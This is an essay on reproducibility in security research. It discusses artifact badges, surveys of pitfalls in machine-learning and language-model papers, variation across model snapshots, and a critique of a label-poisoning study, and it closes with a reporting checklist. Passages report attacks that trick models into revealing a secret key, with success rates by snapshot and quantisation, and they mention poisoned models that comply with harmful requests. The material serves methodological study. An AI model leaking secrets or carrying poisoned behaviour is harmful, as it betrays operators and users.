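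Many conferences now have committees that check artifacts and award badges. *Computer Science Conferences Should Require Nonrepudiable Experimental Results* reports no statistically significant improvement in the availability or functioning of artifacts after security conferences introduced such committees. The paper also points out that the badges for functional and reusable code certify that the code can produce results, not that it produced the numbers in the paper. An author could submit working code but report numbers from a different run that happened to give better results.

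*Measuring Ease of Reuse for Security Research Artifacts with Results-Reproduced Badges* explains that a higher badge, for reproduced results, means independent evaluators used the artifact to reproduce the paper's key claims. The badge doesn't show whether those claims hold on other data, so a poisoning paper could earn it with one pair of digits and five labelled draws.

More recent figures suggest that sharing code has become more common. *Beyond Reproducibility* (2026) found source code for 61% (1,388) of the 2,268 papers published at the same four conferences from 2023 to 2025. The 61% isn't directly comparable with the 41% because it covers all security research, and finding code is easier than getting it to run.

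Chen (2026), in *From Runnable to Verifiable*, went further in a study of 104 papers on using language models and AI agents to confirm software vulnerabilities. Chen could access the artifacts of 59 papers (57%) and tried to run a sample of 18. Ten completed the workflow their authors described, and one more did so after repairs to the software environment. Because the sample is small, the 95% interval for the rate of 10 out of 18 runs from 34% to 75%, so the result does not prove an improvement since 2022.

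Chen also checked 30 reported successes, in which a tool signalled that it had triggered a vulnerability, against a patched version of the software, where the attempt should fail. Poisoning researchers can run a similar check by giving the attack code a budget of zero. If the program still reports damage, flipped labels didn't cause it.

### Ten pitfalls in machine learning for security

Two surveys have measured how often security papers contain known weaknesses. Arp and colleagues defined ten pitfalls and looked for them in 30 papers from the four leading security conferences. Most of those papers use machine learning to detect attacks, but each pitfall has an equivalent in a poisoning experiment.

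| Pitfall | What goes wrong | An example in poisoning research |
|---|---|---|
| Sampling bias | The data do not represent the real problem | One easy pair of digits stands for all ten |
| Label inaccuracy | The reference labels are wrong or unstable | Images that the dataset mislabels count as damage |
| Data snooping | Training uses information unavailable in practice | The attacker optimises against the test data |
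| Spurious correlations | The model learns a shortcut | A detector spots poisoned texts by their length |
| Biased parameter selection | Researchers tune settings on the test data | They choose γ to maximise the new attack's lead |
| Inappropriate baseline | The comparison is missing or weak | No attack flips labels at random |
| Inappropriate measures | The measure does not suit the application | The overall error hides the failure of a rare class |
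| Base rate fallacy | Researchers ignore how rare attacks are | One example in 1,000 is poisoned, so a detector with 1% false alarms raises ten for each hit |
| Lab-only evaluation | Nobody tests realistic conditions | The graph uses raw pixels only |
| Inappropriate threat model | The study ignores a capable attacker | A defence faces only attackers who don't know it |

Sampling bias at least partly affected 90% of the papers, and data snooping affected 73%. Inappropriate threat models, lab-only evaluations and inappropriate measures each affected more than half. Every paper had at least three pitfalls, and the authors discussed only 22% of these instances.

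Two reviewers assessed each paper, with a third to resolve disputes, and their agreement before discussion was high. Arp and colleagues also invited 135 of the papers' authors to comment. The 49 who replied represented 13 of the 30 papers. On average, they agreed with 63% of the findings, and all of them accepted that their own paper might contain at least one pitfall. The researchers picked the 30 papers to cover many topics, so the prevalence figures are weak estimates for security research as a whole. The conclusion that such problems are common is much better supported than any single percentage.

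### Nine pitfalls in research with language models

Evertz, Risse and colleagues (2025), in *Chasing Shadows*, repeated the exercise for large language models. They searched eight leading security and software engineering conferences from 2023 and 2024 and found 72 papers whose methods depended on such models. Every paper had at least one of nine pitfalls, and the papers discussed only 15.7% of the instances.

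The finding about every paper owes much to one pitfall, model ambiguity, which means that a paper doesn't identify the exact model it used. It was fully present in 53 papers and partly present in nine more, and none of the 62 discussed it. The other pitfalls are:

- web data that nobody checked for poisoning;
- unchecked labels from a language model;
- test data that leaked into training;
- training on text written by models;
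- shortcuts unrelated to the task;
- inputs cut short to fit the model;
- one fixed or vague prompt for every model;
- conclusions about models that the researchers didn't test.

Evertz and colleagues counted data leakage in 47 papers, but in 27 of them they rated it only "likely", for instance because the test data had been online before the model's training ended. They also asked seven models to complete 100 commit messages (programmers' notes on code changes) and 100 functions from PrimeVul, a set of vulnerable programs. No model reproduced any of them. The models may still have seen the data, because a model can benefit from an example without being able to reproduce it.

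In a controlled test, adding 20% of the test set to the training data of a small code model raised its F1 score by 0.08 to 0.11. Leaked test data would therefore be a serious problem where it occurred.

They also measured how much code a short input limit would cut off. They report in the text that 49.3% of vulnerable functions in three datasets exceed 512 tokens, but the accompanying table gives an average of 52.8%. The table weights the three datasets equally, while pooling all the functions gives 50.5%, which matches neither figure. The difference is harmless here, but it shows that even careful researchers who study pitfalls can make this kind of mistake.

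In another case study, a small model was trained for ten generations, each on code written by the previous one. The original model's perplexity rose with each generation's code, which shows that the output drifted away from the original data. But perplexity alone doesn't show how many of the programs stopped working.

### Models that change or disappear

The case study on model ambiguity matters most for anyone repeating a published result. Evertz and colleagues rebuilt a published method for detecting hate speech whose authors had identified their model only as "GPT-4", a name shared by several snapshots, or fixed versions. The table shows how three of them performed on the same posts.

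| Snapshot | Accuracy (%) | Precision (%) | Recall (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-4-0613 | 88.7 | 87.1 | 82.1 |
| gpt-4-0125-preview | 77.2 | 95.5 | 41.0 |
| gpt-4.1-2025-04-14 | 82.5 | 88.1 | 61.5 |

Recall, the share of hateful posts that the model caught, was twice as high with one snapshot as with another. A researcher who picked the one with lower recall might conclude that the method doesn't work. Evertz and colleagues note that better prompts could probably reduce the gap.

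They also made 1,000 attempts per model to trick it into revealing a secret key. The attacks succeeded 4.6% of the time against one snapshot of GPT-3.5 Turbo and 16.1% against the next, a far larger difference than chance would explain.

Open models vary too, because distributors often quantise them, storing their weights with fewer bits to save memory. CodeLlama 7B with 4-bit weights leaked the key in 15.5% of attempts when it came from one distributor and 58.2% when it came from another. The full-precision versions were almost equal, at 18.2% and 19.4%. Evertz and colleagues suggest that models with 2-bit or 3-bit weights are more vulnerable, but one of their Llama 2 versions was most resistant with 2-bit weights. The results are stronger evidence that the version matters than that fewer bits always make a model more vulnerable.

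These models date from 2023 to 2025, and newer ones have since replaced them. Once a provider withdraws a snapshot, nobody can reproduce a result that depended on it, and researchers can only replicate the claim on another model. FICS Research's *The Reproducibility Revolution* (2025) notes that exact reproduction can also be impossible in fields where the data change over time.

Researchers who train their own models for poisoning experiments avoid only part of the problem. Souly and colleagues used GPT-4o to judge whether their poisoned models had complied with harmful requests. If GPT-4o changes, the same responses could yield a different attack success rate. Publishing the responses with GPT-4o's judgments would let others reassess the responses using people or another model.

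### The threats section of the main example

Unlike most authors in the two surveys, Franci and colleagues named many of the weaknesses in their own experiments. In their threats-to-validity section, they defend the results with several claims, some of which establish more than others.

To support internal validity, they write that they reused established implementations, tested their own code by hand and ran the older attacks with their inventors' released code. These steps make a bug in label propagation itself unlikely, but they do not show whether the parts worked together, including whether the older attacks ran properly on this victim. Publishing a small test with a known result alongside the code would be stronger evidence. In the chain of four points, for example, both labelled points should have a major influence range of 1, and flipping the positive label should cause exactly one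 error.

They also argue that the unpoisoned models' small errors show the setup was appropriate. The clean error was small on MNIST, but not on cats and ships. Even a low clean error shows only that the victim model worked before the attack, not that the comparison between attacks was fair.

They defend their choice of datasets by saying that MNIST and CIFAR-10 are established and that earlier semi-supervised learning research used RCV1. This makes it unlikely that they built or picked data to suit their attack, but it doesn't address whether the data resemble any real victim's.

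Franci and colleagues cite precedent for the two-class tasks. Liu and colleagues had used the digits 1 and 7, and the two-class version of RCV1 comes from a public collection. But Liu and colleagues' classification experiments didn't include CIFAR-10, and Franci and colleagues give no reason for choosing cats and ships. The precedent therefore supports using two classes, but not the choice of cats and ships, on which the influence attack had some of its largest leads.

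The paper handles the randomness of the labelled draws by repeating the runs, which rules out a result that rests on one lucky draw. It names RCV1 as the dataset most likely to produce outliers in further runs. This caveat is useful because the influence attack's lead over the older attacks was also smallest on RCV1.

On construct validity, they call the error rate a natural measure and note that earlier researchers used it. This is reasonable for an attack that aims to cause as many errors as possible. But they don't establish which error matters to the victim, and on RCV1 which attack did better depended on whether transductive or inductive error was measured.

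Finally, they call the principle of measuring influence "universally applicable" and expect their key conclusions to hold elsewhere. No experiment could contradict the first claim, because influence can be measured in any graph, whether or not the attack works there. They also say that only more experiments can reduce the risk.

### Two claims rewritten so that readers can test them

A statement about validity is most useful when it says what result would prove it wrong. The claim about repeated draws could read as follows, if the data supported it:

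> We ran every attack on the same labelled draws and publish the error from each run. We claim that the influence attack causes a higher transductive error on cats and ships than the probabilistic attack on at least 90% of draws, at every budget we tested.

A reader could test this claim at one budget by running both attacks on 20 new draws. If the claim is true, the influence attack would win 15 times or fewer only about 4% of the time, so that result would be good evidence against it. Claiming that the error stays within the range of the first five draws would be much worse, because a sixth draw falls outside that range a third of the time even when nothing has changed.

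Stating the claim this way also shows how many runs are needed to support it. An attack that wins on only 55% of all draws would still win five out of five about 5% of the time, so five wins in five runs support little more than "the attack usually wins". To support, with the same confidence, a claim that the attack wins on at least 90% of draws, it would have to win on 29 out of 29.

The claim about two classes could become:

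> We tested one pair of CIFAR-10 classes, cats and ships. With 5% of the images labelled and 5% of those labels flipped, the influence attack added 14.5 points of transductive error. We expect it to add at least 10 points on most of the 45 pairs, but we have not tested any others.

A reader could then draw ten pairs at random. If the attack added 10 points on at most one of them, the authors' expectation would almost certainly be wrong, because such a result would occur less than 1% of the time if the expectation were right. Unlike the appeal to precedent, the rewritten claim separates what the authors measured from what they expect.

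Le is equally candid in a literature review that calls on others to report a complete search record. Le admits that the review's own record is missing, lists what is absent, such as the wording of each query and the number of results, and says that the review fails its own standard. The remedy Le gives is to release the record. These details let readers judge how much the gap matters.

### A reporting checklist

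1. Put the code, and the data or a script that downloads them, in a permanent archive under the authors' names. Mark the version that produced the paper.
2. List the labelled examples in every draw, not only the random seeds, because a new library version may turn the same seed into a different draw.
3. Record every setting, including the scaling of the features, the value of γ and the library versions. For language models, add the snapshot, the access date and any quantisation.
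4. Give the budget as a count and as a share of a stated total, and save the list of labels that each attack flipped.
5. Publish the result of every run, and build all tables, including those in the appendix, from that one file.
6. Save model responses and judges' verdicts if a closed model took part in the evaluation.
7. Include a small test with a known answer and a run with a budget of zero.
8. Name the datasets, class pairs and attacks that the researchers tried and left out.
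9. For each threat to validity, state which claim it affects, what the researchers did about it and what new result would show that it matters.
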